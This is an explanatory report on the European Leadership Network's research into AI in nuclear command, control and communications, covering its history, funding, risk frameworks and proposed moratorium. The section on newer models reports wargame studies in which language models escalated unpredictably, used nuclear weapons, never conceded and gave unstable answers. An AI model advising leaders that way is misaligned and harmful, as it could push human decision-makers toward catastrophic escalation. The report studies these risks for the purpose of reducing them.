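# The European Leadership Network's work on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk

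## What is the European Leadership Network, and why did it take up AI and nuclear weapons?

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London think tank whose members are current and former politicians, military officers, diplomats and business people. It works on European security, especially on preventing unintended war. The ELN's *About* page lists over 450 members and a multinational staff in London and Berlin. Since 2020, some of its staff have studied how artificial intelligence and other new technologies could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons, with funding from governments and foundations. The ELN is separate from ELNET, a pro-Israel group with the same full name. ELNET takes elected officials on trips to Israel and lobbies on foreign policy, according to The Intercept's *Meet the U.S. Donors Funding ELNET, the AIPAC of Europe* (2025).

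### Nuclear command and the states that run it

Any state with nuclear weapons needs to be able to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to the crews who hold the weapons. Specialists call the system for doing this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, and the term covers procedures and people as well as sensors and networks. For early warning, satellites and radars look for missile launches, and analysts judge whether what they see is real. Decision support combines those warnings with other available intelligence to give a head of government a picture of events and a set of options that can be understood quickly. The communications links have the difficult job of delivering genuine orders even while the network is under attack, without ever delivering one that nobody gave.

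All of this may have to happen fast. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes less, so an official who doubts a warning has little time to check it. This time pressure makes AI attractive. Alice Saltini, a specialist on AI and nuclear policy who has worked for the ELN, sees some benefit in using it cautiously. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) explained that software can automate parts of the work and sift very large amounts of data, which could improve intelligence collection and leaders' grasp of a situation.

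The same speed can let an error spread further before anyone catches it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists reliability, transparency and human oversight as the serious concerns about AI inside NC3, along with false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a failure to warn of a real one. Making a given detector more sensitive generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and neither is tolerable with nuclear weapons.

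Another worry is that AI could weaken strategic stability even if no machine malfunctions. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. It rests largely on second-strike capability, meaning each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. If a government comes to believe that a rival's AI can find its hidden submarines, it will be nervous about waiting, even if the belief is false. SIPRI describes the wider pattern as a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like a threat to another, and the fear of falling behind can push a state to build more AI into its own systems even if it doubts their reliability. Part of the problem is therefore what governments believe about each other, and outsiders can work on that. This partly explains why a European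 charity with no weapons and no access to any state's NC3 might have something useful to contribute.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats call them the P5. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty. The treaty obliges the P5 to pursue disarmament, and the other members ask the P5 about their progress at regular review conferences, most recently in New York in April and May 2026. ELN staff attended all three preparatory meetings for that conference and planned two events at it.

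Talks between governments are called Track 1. Track 2 talks are unofficial and take place among experts and former officials. Because they cannot commit their governments to anything, they can say things a serving diplomat could not. The ELN is well suited to Track 2 because its staff organise such dialogues, according to the European Leadership Network's *Staff* page, and its members are the sort of people who take part in them. The distinction matters for AI because much of the subject is technical. The summary of the ELN's 2023 study of the P5, on the European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* page, assigns technical subjects to Track 2, including practical ways to assure human oversight.

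### From disarmament to new technology

The ELN gives 2011 as its founding year. *The European Leadership Network* (2011), an article published that April, puts the start in June 2010 and traces it to a partnership between two British bodies: the Top Level Group, a cross-party group of parliamentarians who favoured multilateral nuclear disarmament, and the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The two dates are compatible because the network began to meet about eight months before the company behind it was incorporated, which the Charity Commission's *European Leadership Network* entry dates to 8 February 2011.

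The network was originally called the European Leadership Network for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which accurately described its work. Its founders were inspired by President Obama's 2009 speech in Prague, which called for progress towards nuclear disarmament. They wanted to connect a scattered European debate on nuclear questions, strengthen Europe's voice in it, and give senior figures a place to work out proposals together. Early members included Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, and George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO.

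Des Browne, a co-founder, has chaired the board from the beginning. He was a Labour member of Parliament from 1997 to 2010 and, as Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, was the minister responsible for the country's nuclear forces. According to the European Leadership Network's *Des Browne* profile, he convened the Top Level Group from October 2009 to March 2014 and has been vice chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, since 2014. His recent writing for the ELN extends well beyond weapons. In December 2025, for example, he and Robert Berg proposed an International Fund for Peace, with the responsible use of technology as one of several elements.

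The other co-founder, Ian Kearns, ran the organisation day to day until July 2016. He came from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, and already knew Robertson. By the European Leadership Network's account, Kearns had been deputy chair of a commission on national security at the institute, which Robertson co-chaired.

At the end of 2013 the network widened its remit from nuclear disarmament to European security at large, and the company changed its name the following July. In November 2014 it published a study of close military encounters between Russian and Western forces, in which a pilot's misjudgement could have started an unwanted conflict. Newspapers in several countries covered the study. The ELN now lists among its concerns the dangers of unintended war, the risks from new military technologies and the absence of dialogue and arms control. AI in nuclear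 command falls under all three, so taking up the subject required no great change of direction. A misreading inside an early-warning system could escalate a crisis much as a pilot's misjudgement could. When the ELN began a project on several technologies in 2020, it could treat them as further sources of the same risk. It later created a post for this work, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *European Leadership Network* entry lists Sylvia Mishra as its "New Tech Nuclear Officer".

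The ELN's membership also suited the problem, as it has included Russians, Turks and Ukrainians as well as people from the European Union. In 2015 Browne shared an American award for nuclear security with Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, partly for their work in the network. The network's reach in Russia has since shrunk, and the Russian authorities banned it in 2025 as an "undesirable organisation".

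Sir Adam Thomson succeeded Kearns, coming directly from his post as British ambassador to NATO. In the NTI's *ELN Names New Director* announcement, Browne said the appointment came "as we complete our founding phase". Thomson served from November 2016 to December 2024, according to the European Leadership Network's *Adam Thomson* profile. Announcing his departure in *A personal note from the Director of the ELN*, Thomson (2024) wrote that income and staffing had tripled in his eight years. Jane Kinninmont, the director of policy and impact, also served as acting director before she left to run the charity UNA-UK in June 2025. Robert Ondrejcsák has been executive director since March 2025. The European Leadership Network's *Robert Ondrejcsák* profile describes a career in Slovak defence policy, including two periods as state secretary at the defence ministry and five years as ambassador in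 London. Browne still chairs the board of eleven trustees, which includes Sir Malcolm Rifkind, another former British defence secretary, and Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain.

### Who pays

The ELN is small. In the year to 28 February 2025 it had 15 employees, took in £1,267,560 and spent £1,120,447, according to its Charity Commission filing. If staffing did triple under Thomson, about five people worked there in 2016. The ELN reported all its income as donations and legacies, a category that here includes grants. Three government grants made up £386,096, or 30 per cent of the total. The register does not name the governments or the donors who gave the remaining £881,000 or so.

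For the work on AI and new technology the project pages are more informative, because they credit their backers.

The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported the 2023 study of AI in the P5's nuclear command, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023). Saltini wrote it while she was the ELN's research coordinator. The bureau also sponsored a similar report, *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that Saltini later joined as an adviser.

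Germany is the main government supporting the broader project, which covers several technologies. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* page credits the German Federal Foreign Office, along with the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, NTI and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. German money also supports NURIST, a prototype that uses machine learning to simulate how much a given risk-reduction measure would calm an escalating crisis. In the programme for its 2026 conference events, the European Leadership Network (2026) named Norway as the sponsor of a separate project on protecting the NPT.

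Carnegie also has an interest in a joint project by the ELN, the Arms Control Association (a Washington group) and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which are to produce a menu of specific options for keeping AI safe in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page presents the project as a response to Carnegie's call for ways to reduce the nuclear dangers of new technology. The MacArthur Foundation's support was larger and less specific. Its *Grant Search* record shows $1,829,600 awarded between 2018 and 2022, including five grants from its nuclear programme. The last of these, $250,000 over two years, was for bringing new people into the nuclear debate. It would be wrong to count the full $1,829,600 as spending on AI. The same caution applies to NATO's science programme, which supported a recent series of ELN reports (European Leadership Network) on NATO's partners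 in the Indo-Pacific. The EU consortium's website lists the ELN in its directory, but that is not evidence of a grant.

A government grant does not show that the government dictated a finding. Officials can pay for research because they want to know the answer, and Germany, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on an alliance that does, has good reason to want one. But a funder certainly influences which questions get asked. The State Department paid for a comparison of five nuclear powers, including the United States, so American officials had an interest in how their own country came out of it. Settling whether that interest mattered would require the grant agreement, especially any terms on whether the funder could see drafts, request changes or delay publication. Without it, the best evidence is whether ELN papers ever recommend something the government paying for them would dislike.

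The ELN's overall finances give more cause for concern than any single grant. It reported no investments and no endowment, and at the end of February 2025 it owed about £479,000 and held assets of about £230,000. The gap is less alarming if part of the debt is grant money received ahead of the work, which charities commonly record as a liability, but either way the ELN has little to fall back on and needs its next grant. This does not mean that anyone alters a conclusion to win funding, but the temptation is much stronger than it would be for an institute living off its own capital.

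NTI's support raises a different problem, because Browne chairs the ELN and is also vice chairman of NTI, which helps to fund the ELN's technology project. An older version of the ELN's *Des Browne* page says that members of its executive board help with fundraising, which is normal for a charity. Both organisations disclose his two roles, and the ELN has a conflict-of-interest policy for trustees. Even so, the overlap makes NTI's support poor evidence of what an independent outsider thinks of the ELN's work. Similarly, across the field, a handful of American foundations and one State Department bureau pay several institutes to study AI in NC3, and researchers move between those institutes, so agreement among their reports is weaker evidence than the number of institutes would suggest.

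### An institution without positions

ELN publications carry a disclaimer that has become more explicit over time. The 2023 P5 study carried the usual statement that the author's opinions did not necessarily reflect the position of the ELN or all of its members, which left open that the ELN might have a position. The version accompanying *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (Baldus, Meier and colleagues, 2026) states that the network as an institution "holds no formal policy positions".

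The rule is practical for a network of over 450 people from rival parties and, at times, hostile countries. They would not agree on a position on nuclear deterrence, and trying to impose one would drive out some of the members who make the network valuable. The rule also lets the staff publish people who disagree. The 2026 collection includes both Hans Blix, the former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an organiser from the student wing of Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement. Members who want to speak together sign a statement by name, as 68 of them did in May 2015 in support of the NPT.

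The rule seems inconsistent with some of the ELN's other descriptions of itself. Its staff page refers to preparing "ELN policy recommendations". Under its governing document, its charitable purposes include recommending measures which "in the trustees' opinion" are likely to prevent or resolve conflict, and the trustees' opinion would seem to be an institutional one. The document also requires the charity's activities to be balanced and impartial, so perhaps the most natural reading is that the ELN promotes the avoidance of war without endorsing any particular way to achieve it.

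This makes the ELN's influence harder to assess. A proposal to keep AI out of some part of nuclear command represents only the views of the person who wrote it or the people who signed it, and a minister who welcomes one ELN paper may still disagree with the next. Critics also cannot hold the organisation to a recommendation that it published and promoted at the United Nations but never adopted as its own.

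## How did the ELN study AI in nuclear command, and how does its risk framework work?

One such proposal, to keep the most advanced AI out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear command, comes from Alice Saltini's 2023 study of the P5, which the State Department funded. Saltini examined how the five states use or hope to use AI in NC3, how their views of the danger differ, and whether they agree enough to accept common limits. Because governments disclose very little about this, she relied on published writing and what experts told her in confidence.

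### Four bibliographies and two workshops

The ELN commissioned experts outside government to survey the open literature in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. Saltini wrote the British survey, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), and separately used open sources to research the United States.

The country studies had very different amounts of material to draw on. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found no official French document directly about AI in NC3, and only a few papers by academics and think tanks. She attributed this partly to the small number of specialists and partly to officials who feel that talk of AI would compromise the "purity" of nuclear deterrence. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command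 and control*, had far more material. Chinese technical authors discuss using AI to recognise an attack, improve command systems and even give missile launchers more autonomy, while official papers insist on human control of weapons in general. In the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Oleg Shakirov found two groups of authors, military specialists and scholars of international relations, whose work only occasionally overlaps. He proposed a shared glossary and "fear-mapping", in which states list the disasters they fear and work out how to avoid each one.

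Saltini's comparison has these gaps too. Her table of what each state wants from AI has five headings: early warning, intelligence, decision support, targeting and secure communications. She found official sources under every heading for the United States and under none for Russia. The official entries for American and Chinese early warning record a wish for better early warning, but not a plan to use AI for it. In her 2025 brief, Saltini acknowledged that no official American source specifically tied AI to the nuclear domain.

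The survey findings were presented at an initial workshop. A later workshop brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from industry, with experts from all five states, for two tabletop exercises (discussions in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis). The crises centred on a belief that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools.

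Saltini drew five observations from the exercises. AI added so much information that it risked overloading the players, and many of them preferred traditional systems for both early warning and data analysis. Players were more likely to trust AI advice that matched what they already believed, so an aggressive recommendation would appeal to someone already inclined to attack but not to a cautious colleague. Younger participants in particular showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Players often could not tell whether an AI system was reliable until the crisis had passed, so they stressed the need for human supervision and for systems whose reasoning a person could follow. They also wanted early-warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data, so that one could check another.

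These observations come without participant counts or statistics. The remark about age is the weakest, because in a small group the younger people may also differ from the older ones in profession, rank or nationality. The preference for traditional systems and the automation bias are opposite tendencies. Both could be real, in different people, but the study doesn't show which was more common, and a government would need to know that to decide how to train its officers. The case for separate warning systems is stronger because it is an argument about how errors spread, so it doesn't depend on how many participants made it.

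### Where the five states agree and differ

Saltini found that all five states see AI as useful for early warning, intelligence, decision support and resilient communications. They all recognise that operators could put too much trust in data that is wrong or corrupted by an enemy, and fear that a rival will adopt advanced AI first. She also inferred from open records that none would accept fully automating nuclear decisions. The survey researchers took the same view at a panel in March 2024, but the speakers also noted that states interpret "human in the loop" differently, according to *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), a summary by VCDNP, the Vienna disarmament centre that co-hosted the event.

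"Human in the loop" can cover very different arrangements. Suppose one program classifies a radar track as an incoming missile, another ranks the possible responses, and a president has six minutes to choose from the list. A person has made the decision, as every state says it wants, but software has determined nearly everything that person knew. In 2023 the United States, Britain and France said explicitly that humans would decide. China's official position did not mention nuclear weapons, and Russia's was even less clear. Governments have since made further pledges without settling what the words mean. SIPRI's (2026) survey of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States still had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because governments had not been clear. Su, who co-wrote the Chinese survey, has argued for moving beyond "human in the loop" to specify how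 much control is necessary and to set red lines for the extent and type of AI.

Saltini also expected doctrine to shape what each state builds. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it should care most about detecting an incoming strike and being able to retaliate. The other four do not rule out first use and might place more value on rapid decision support. Britain, which always has at least one missile submarine on patrol, would want secure links to it. These expectations are plausible, but they are deduced from doctrine rather than from evidence of what any state has installed. Early warning matters to all five states, so doctrine separates their priorities less than one might expect. Openness also varies, from relatively high in the United States to very low in Russia, so some apparent differences in policy may only reflect how much each government publishes.

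### How the framework sorts risks

The framework is meant to help a government judge whether a particular AI model is safe enough for a particular job in NC3. It separates the risks of the technology itself from the risks that come from where and how people use it.

On the technological side, transparency is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Generalisability is its ability to handle different tasks and subjects, and performance is how well it handles them. Scalability is how much it improves with more data and computing power. Reliability covers confident false outputs (hallucinations), vulnerability to cyber attack, and poor alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour departs from human values or escapes human control. Saltini argued that performance is a source of risk because larger and more capable models bring new dangers, and reliability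 problems grow along with them.

Integration risk depends on the job and on the system's autonomy. Saltini sorted jobs by the impact of a failure:

| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, optimising communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations, identifying targets |
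| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Autonomy has three levels. Light automation covers a single task, a semi-autonomous system leaves crucial decisions to a person, and a fully autonomous one acts without human intervention.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for example, has the same technological profile in every job. It is versatile and capable, but it sometimes states falsehoods with confidence, and nobody can fully trace how it arrives at an answer. Suppose a military first uses it to optimise communication paths by routing messages around congested or broken links. The impact of a mistake is low, because the network can detect that a message has not arrived and ordinary software can try another route, so even full autonomy might be tolerable.

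The same military then uses the model to suggest courses of action to a president in a crisis. The job is now high-impact. The system has less autonomy than before, since the president makes the decision, but the danger is much greater. A bad answer may misstate the enemy's motives or omit the option of waiting and still look like a sensible memo, with no error message to warn anyone.

The framework handles this contrast well, and it usefully shows that a model's safety can't be judged until someone specifies its job. It is less helpful when the factors conflict. Saltini assigned no weights or scores, so two officials could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether a fully autonomous low-impact system is riskier than a lightly automated high-impact one. The scales also overlap, because the only example of a very high impact is autonomous retaliation, which already assumes full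 autonomy. A low rating for message routing makes sense on an ordinary day, but during an attack the lost message could be an order to stand down.

The same software can also move between impact categories depending on how people use its output. Software that counts vehicles in satellite images of a missile base is analysing sensor data, which has a moderate impact. If the vehicles are fuelling trucks and an officer is watching for signs of a launch, the software is identifying launch preparations, which has a high impact. The use can change quickly, without any change to the code. A government that wanted to avoid a restriction on high-impact uses could truthfully describe its system as image analysis.

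### The proposed moratorium

Saltini recommended that the P5 use the framework as the basis for a moratorium on integrating cutting-edge deep-learning models, especially large language models, into the parts of NC3 where integration is riskiest. Deep-learning models pass data through many layers of artificial neurons. They are very capable, but their workings are hard to follow. The older rule-based automation that has been in NC3 since the Cold War would stay.

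It is unclear when the pause would end. In the study, it lasts until the models become "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. In a summary on the ELN's website, Saltini instead wrote that it would last until a comprehensive risk framework is agreed and adopted. At the Vienna panel, she added that states should rigorously evaluate the framework first. Diplomats could agree on a framework in a few years, but complete interpretability may be scientifically unachievable. In a 2025 brief, Saltini reported that no technique could make large models interpretable without some loss of performance. Under the study's stricter condition, a pause that began in 2023 would still be in force at the end of 2026.

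Verification is a bigger obstacle. Satellite images can show missile silos but not the software running in a command bunker. The study proposes no way to check compliance, although Saltini hoped that a pause would start a discussion of verification methods. She also suggested a shared laboratory where countries would test one another's AI applications for weaknesses, but they would have to reveal some of their most closely guarded systems. Without verification, a government that kept its promise would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and Saltini had found that each of the five already fears falling behind.

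Saltini called the framework an initial concept and asked the P5 to develop it. She said that someone would need to turn the profile into a scoring system before it could define a high-risk model. When participants at the Vienna event objected that mapping risks captures only a single moment, she answered that states could apply the same metrics to future uses of AI as well as current ones. This is a fair defence of the framework, which a defence ministry could already use as a checklist for its own purchases, without scores or foreign inspectors. It is a weaker defence of the moratorium, because an agreement among rivals needs a threshold that all of them can recognise, and the study does not set one.

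### What the 2025 brief added

Saltini returned to the subject in a policy brief for an EU seminar, and the ELN republished the brief in February 2025. She grouped the technical problems into four types: unreliability, opacity, susceptibility to cyber threats and misalignment. All four had appeared in the 2023 framework, and the more important changes concerned where AI is used and what backup it has.

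The brief also analyses systems adjacent to NC3. An intelligence platform or a conventional weapons network may have no formal role in nuclear command, but if its AI malfunctions or an enemy feeds it false data, the error can affect the information that leaders use to make nuclear decisions. A ban confined to NC3 would not cover this risk or the danger from a rival's submarine-hunting AI, which the retired American general John Shanahan also raised in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

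Redundancy is also central to the brief. It means using separate systems for the same job so that one can fail safely. Saltini argued that an opaque image-recognition model would be very risky in early warning if nothing checked it, but could be beneficial alongside other systems if its makers had largely dealt with hallucinations and cyber weaknesses. Redundancy works best when the systems fail independently. If two unconnected sensors each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. If both pass their data through the same AI model, one mistake in the model can set off both alarms, and most of the protection is lost. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor catches 99 per cent of them, the two will agree on only about 98 per cent.

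Saltini therefore derived a simple threshold: a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. This improves on the 2023 categories because it avoids the argument over whether satellite analysis is moderate or high in impact. An official only has to ask what would happen if the output were wrong. The threshold is easiest to apply to sensors, because a second instrument can be used to check the first. It is harder to apply to advice to a president, because no independent instrument measures whether a recommendation was wise.

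### Reliability and escalation in newer models

In 2023 Saltini wrote that language models had a significant error rate. That assessment described much weaker systems than today's. But even a low error rate would not be enough for nuclear warning, where it also matters whether a model indicates when it cannot give a reliable answer.

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of factual questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate would be only 6 per cent. Another model could answer just as many correctly and respond "I don't know" to all the others. This difference favours assessing models individually, as the framework does, over applying one rule to all cutting-edge models. Even then, a test of factual questions would be a poor substitute for testing a model on radar data.

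The 2025 brief illustrates misalignment with a war game from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, a single model ran all eight simulated nations, which chose among 27 actions over 14 turns. The experimenters tested five models. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date. Saltini noted that the experimenters had tested the models without modifying them, and that developers could probably train them to behave differently.

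Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that an even smaller intervention might reduce escalation. They reran part of the game with one small model and told it, in fewer than fifty words, to reflect on ways to de-escalate before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and it took no nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. But if such a short instruction can reduce escalation this much, a different one might increase it. The game also did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their aims.

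In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, but none ever made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This is worrying because leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to decide, although the deadlines came with particular scenarios and Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

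In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint than Payne did. They put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, though the models threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's results cover whole games rather than single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in roughly 28 per cent of games. The rest presumably comes from the choice of models and the pressure of a continuing contest. Neither experiment included human players for comparison or covered the models released in the autumn of 2026.

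The instability of the answers is the more useful finding for Saltini's framework. When Jensen and colleagues asked an escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in just 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The language of the prompt can also affect the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent held the earlier moves of a two-nation game fixed and found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

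The framework's list of reliability risks does not include this kind of inconsistency, which would worsen the confirmation bias seen in the ELN's exercises. An adviser who already favours a nuclear threat and gets a cautious answer from the model may only have to ask again to get one that supports it.

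## How does the ELN assess cyber attack, several new technologies at once, and human bias?

Saltini's framework is for assessing one AI system in one role. A broader ELN project, begun in 2020, is based on the claim that new technologies, or what the ELN calls emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), create risks in combination that nobody would find by studying each one alone.

If a convincing fake video showed a rival president announcing a nuclear attack, a call on the hotline between the two capitals could expose it. A cyber attack that cut the hotline on a quiet day would be alarming, but nothing else would suggest war. If both happened within the same ten minutes, the leader would have a reason to panic and would have lost the quickest way to check whether the video was real.

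### What the early studies found

The project began when a centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, reviewed existing research. Roberts (2021) explained in *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War* that the centre chose about 75 English-language works available by the end of 2020. It favoured works on several technologies at once and thought one or two enough for each line of argument. The collection therefore shows the range of expert opinion but not which view is most common.

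Roberts (2021), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, sorted the arguments and found that many led to opposite conclusions. Better targeting could make a first strike more tempting, while better protection of weapons could make it less so. Attacks on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could turn a conventional war nuclear, but more non-nuclear responses could give leaders an alternative. Roberts also confirmed that experts rarely studied how the technologies interact. He complained that many authors assumed a "disruptive" technology was dangerous when they needed to show it.

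In a second Livermore study, *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) examined those interactions directly by reasoning through five decisions in an escalating regional war, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to launch an all-out attack. They concluded that combinations of technologies could lead to nuclear use in some scenarios and encourage restraint in others. Drones and AI might give a leader a current, accurate picture of events. But if the intelligence agencies, the military and the leader's own staff all used different algorithms, the contradictory results might cause paralysis. The effects could also change during a war, because a cyber weapon that a government reveals early as a signal may no longer work later.

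Durkalec and colleagues relied on reasoning rather than an experiment, and they acknowledged that no such exercise could anticipate every interaction. They also expected politics and emotion to outweigh technology in many cases. Their study gives good reasons to examine combinations of technologies, but it does not estimate how much these combinations raise the risk of nuclear war.

The ELN also consulted people who had been close to nuclear decisions. On 15 January 2021 it held an online workshop with the Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm, which had used patents and product announcements to build a worst-case scenario. *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021) describes one version, in which a nuclear-armed autocracy has attacked a nuclear-armed democracy. An unknown group causes a satellite collision, and the spreading damage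 destroys much of the world's capacity in space. Unproven drones replace the lost sensors and produce so much data that commanders need AI to sort it. Malware then corrupts the AI and cuts the links to the drones, which start acting on their own. When the leaders need to talk, deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video or audio) present several convincing versions of the enemy leadership.

Some participants thought nuclear weapons were more likely to be used because of a misreading or miscalculation, probably during a conventional war, than in a deliberate strategic attack. They saw particular danger in shorter-range, lower-yield weapons, which might be harder to shield from the effects of new technology. They also wanted to keep a human in the loop.

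The workshop is much weaker evidence that technology would overwhelm leaders, because the scenario already assumed that it would. The published outline ends with the words "Complexity has defeated us." Yet the ELN reported that the process had "validated assumptions" about added uncertainty and shorter decision times. This is close to the mistake Roberts criticised. The ELN also counted 20 former senior practitioners, but the participant list in the workshop report names nine decision-makers and nine organisers. The decision-makers did include people with relevant experience, such as Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe.

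Younger experts considered similar questions at a later workshop. The ELN reported that they expected different things from the technology and were "unburdened by deep involvement in nuclear decision making".

### How the GSA Framework works

In July 2024 the project produced its main practical tool, the Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, designed it for states to use immediately, without negotiating with anyone. The framework covers six technologies: AI, autonomous weapons and drones, counter-space weapons, offensive cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technologies. Bianco and Paul left out hypersonic missiles, partly because some ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds.

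A government starts by identifying a risk at one of three levels. Technology-inherent risks include malfunctions, cyber attacks and a lack of computing power. Operational risks come from how people use the technology, as when poorly trained staff trust a faulty output. Strategic risks affect the balance between states, as when a government deploys a system before testing it properly because it fears a rival. One event can pass through all three levels, for example if a model produces a false warning, an officer accepts it without checking, and a rival sees forces going on alert.

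For each risk, the framework lists guardrails, which are steps a state should take, followed by mostly open-ended questions about how well it takes them. The full checklist is the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*. It has 41 guardrails of four kinds:

| Kind of measure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
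| Assessment | 6 | Test NC3 for weaknesses that a cyber attack could exploit |
| Awareness and training | 7 | Teach operators to recognise automation bias |
| Best practice | 22 | Keep backup systems running in parallel |
| Pledge | 6 | Promise not to attack an adversary's NC3 |

Some questings need little more than a yes or no, such as "Are military personnel adequately trained to recognise signals of a potential system breach?" Others call for a description, such as "What mechanisms are employed to protect sensitive data and information flows within NC3 systems?" Bianco and Paul intended the guardrails for discussion with the P3 (usually the United States, Britain and France), and offered the questions to states that were less willing to adopt guardrails but might audit themselves. The checklist has no scores and doesn't count any answer as a failure, so a complacent ministry could answer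 every question with reassurances.

### Cyber vulnerability

A cyber attack on nuclear command could corrupt data and cause false positives or false negatives in early warning, the danger Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) focused on in *Technological complexity and risk reduction*. An intruder could also disrupt communications and leave commanders unsure whether an order is genuine, or plant false intelligence that a rival is preparing to strike. Even an attack that only shuts a system down could be serious, because staff who have depended on automation may have lost the skills to work without it.

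AI adds to this exposure. If misleading data can fool the model inside a warning system, an intruder may not need to take control of the system. The software then appears to work normally, and the deception is hard to spot if nobody can trace how the model reached its answer. AI can also help attackers write malicious software faster, though it can help defenders find and repair weaknesses.

Fear of an intrusion can itself be dangerous. A government that discovers one may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its forces. If it suspects the latter, it may feel pressure to use its weapons while it still can.

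Encryption protects orders from forgery, but Pogrebna and colleagues warned that quantum computers might eventually break widely used methods. A newly discovered mathematical weakness could do the same without a quantum computer. The ELN relies on open sources and expert discussion, so it can explain these dangers but cannot show how well any particular state has protected itself.

### A worked example

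Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war. An intruder alters the data reaching one side's early-warning network, and an AI model reports a missile launch with high confidence. Meanwhile, a deepfake of the enemy president announcing a strike spreads online. A duty officer takes the video as confirmation of the warning, and the country's leader has ten minutes to respond.

Several GSA questions could have exposed weaknesses beforehand. One is how a state establishes what normal activity on its systems looks like, and answering it might have revealed that nobody was monitoring this data feed. Another is what criteria trigger a review of an automated decision, and answering that might have shown that high-confidence warnings went straight to the leader without review. The questions about crisis communications could have revealed that nobody had tested the line to the enemy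 capital.

The questions about deepfakes would have helped less. The framework recommends that states digitally sign official media so that recipients can verify it. But someone could present a fake as a leaked recording, which nobody would expect to be signed. Other questions concern whether a state can detect fakes and trace their origin, though tracing one could easily take longer than a missile's flight.

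The questions about backup systems might even have given false reassurance. A state with two warning systems could honestly call its backup robust, because no question covers whether both rely on the same data or the same AI model. Players in the ELN's 2023 exercises had wanted to avoid such shared dependence.

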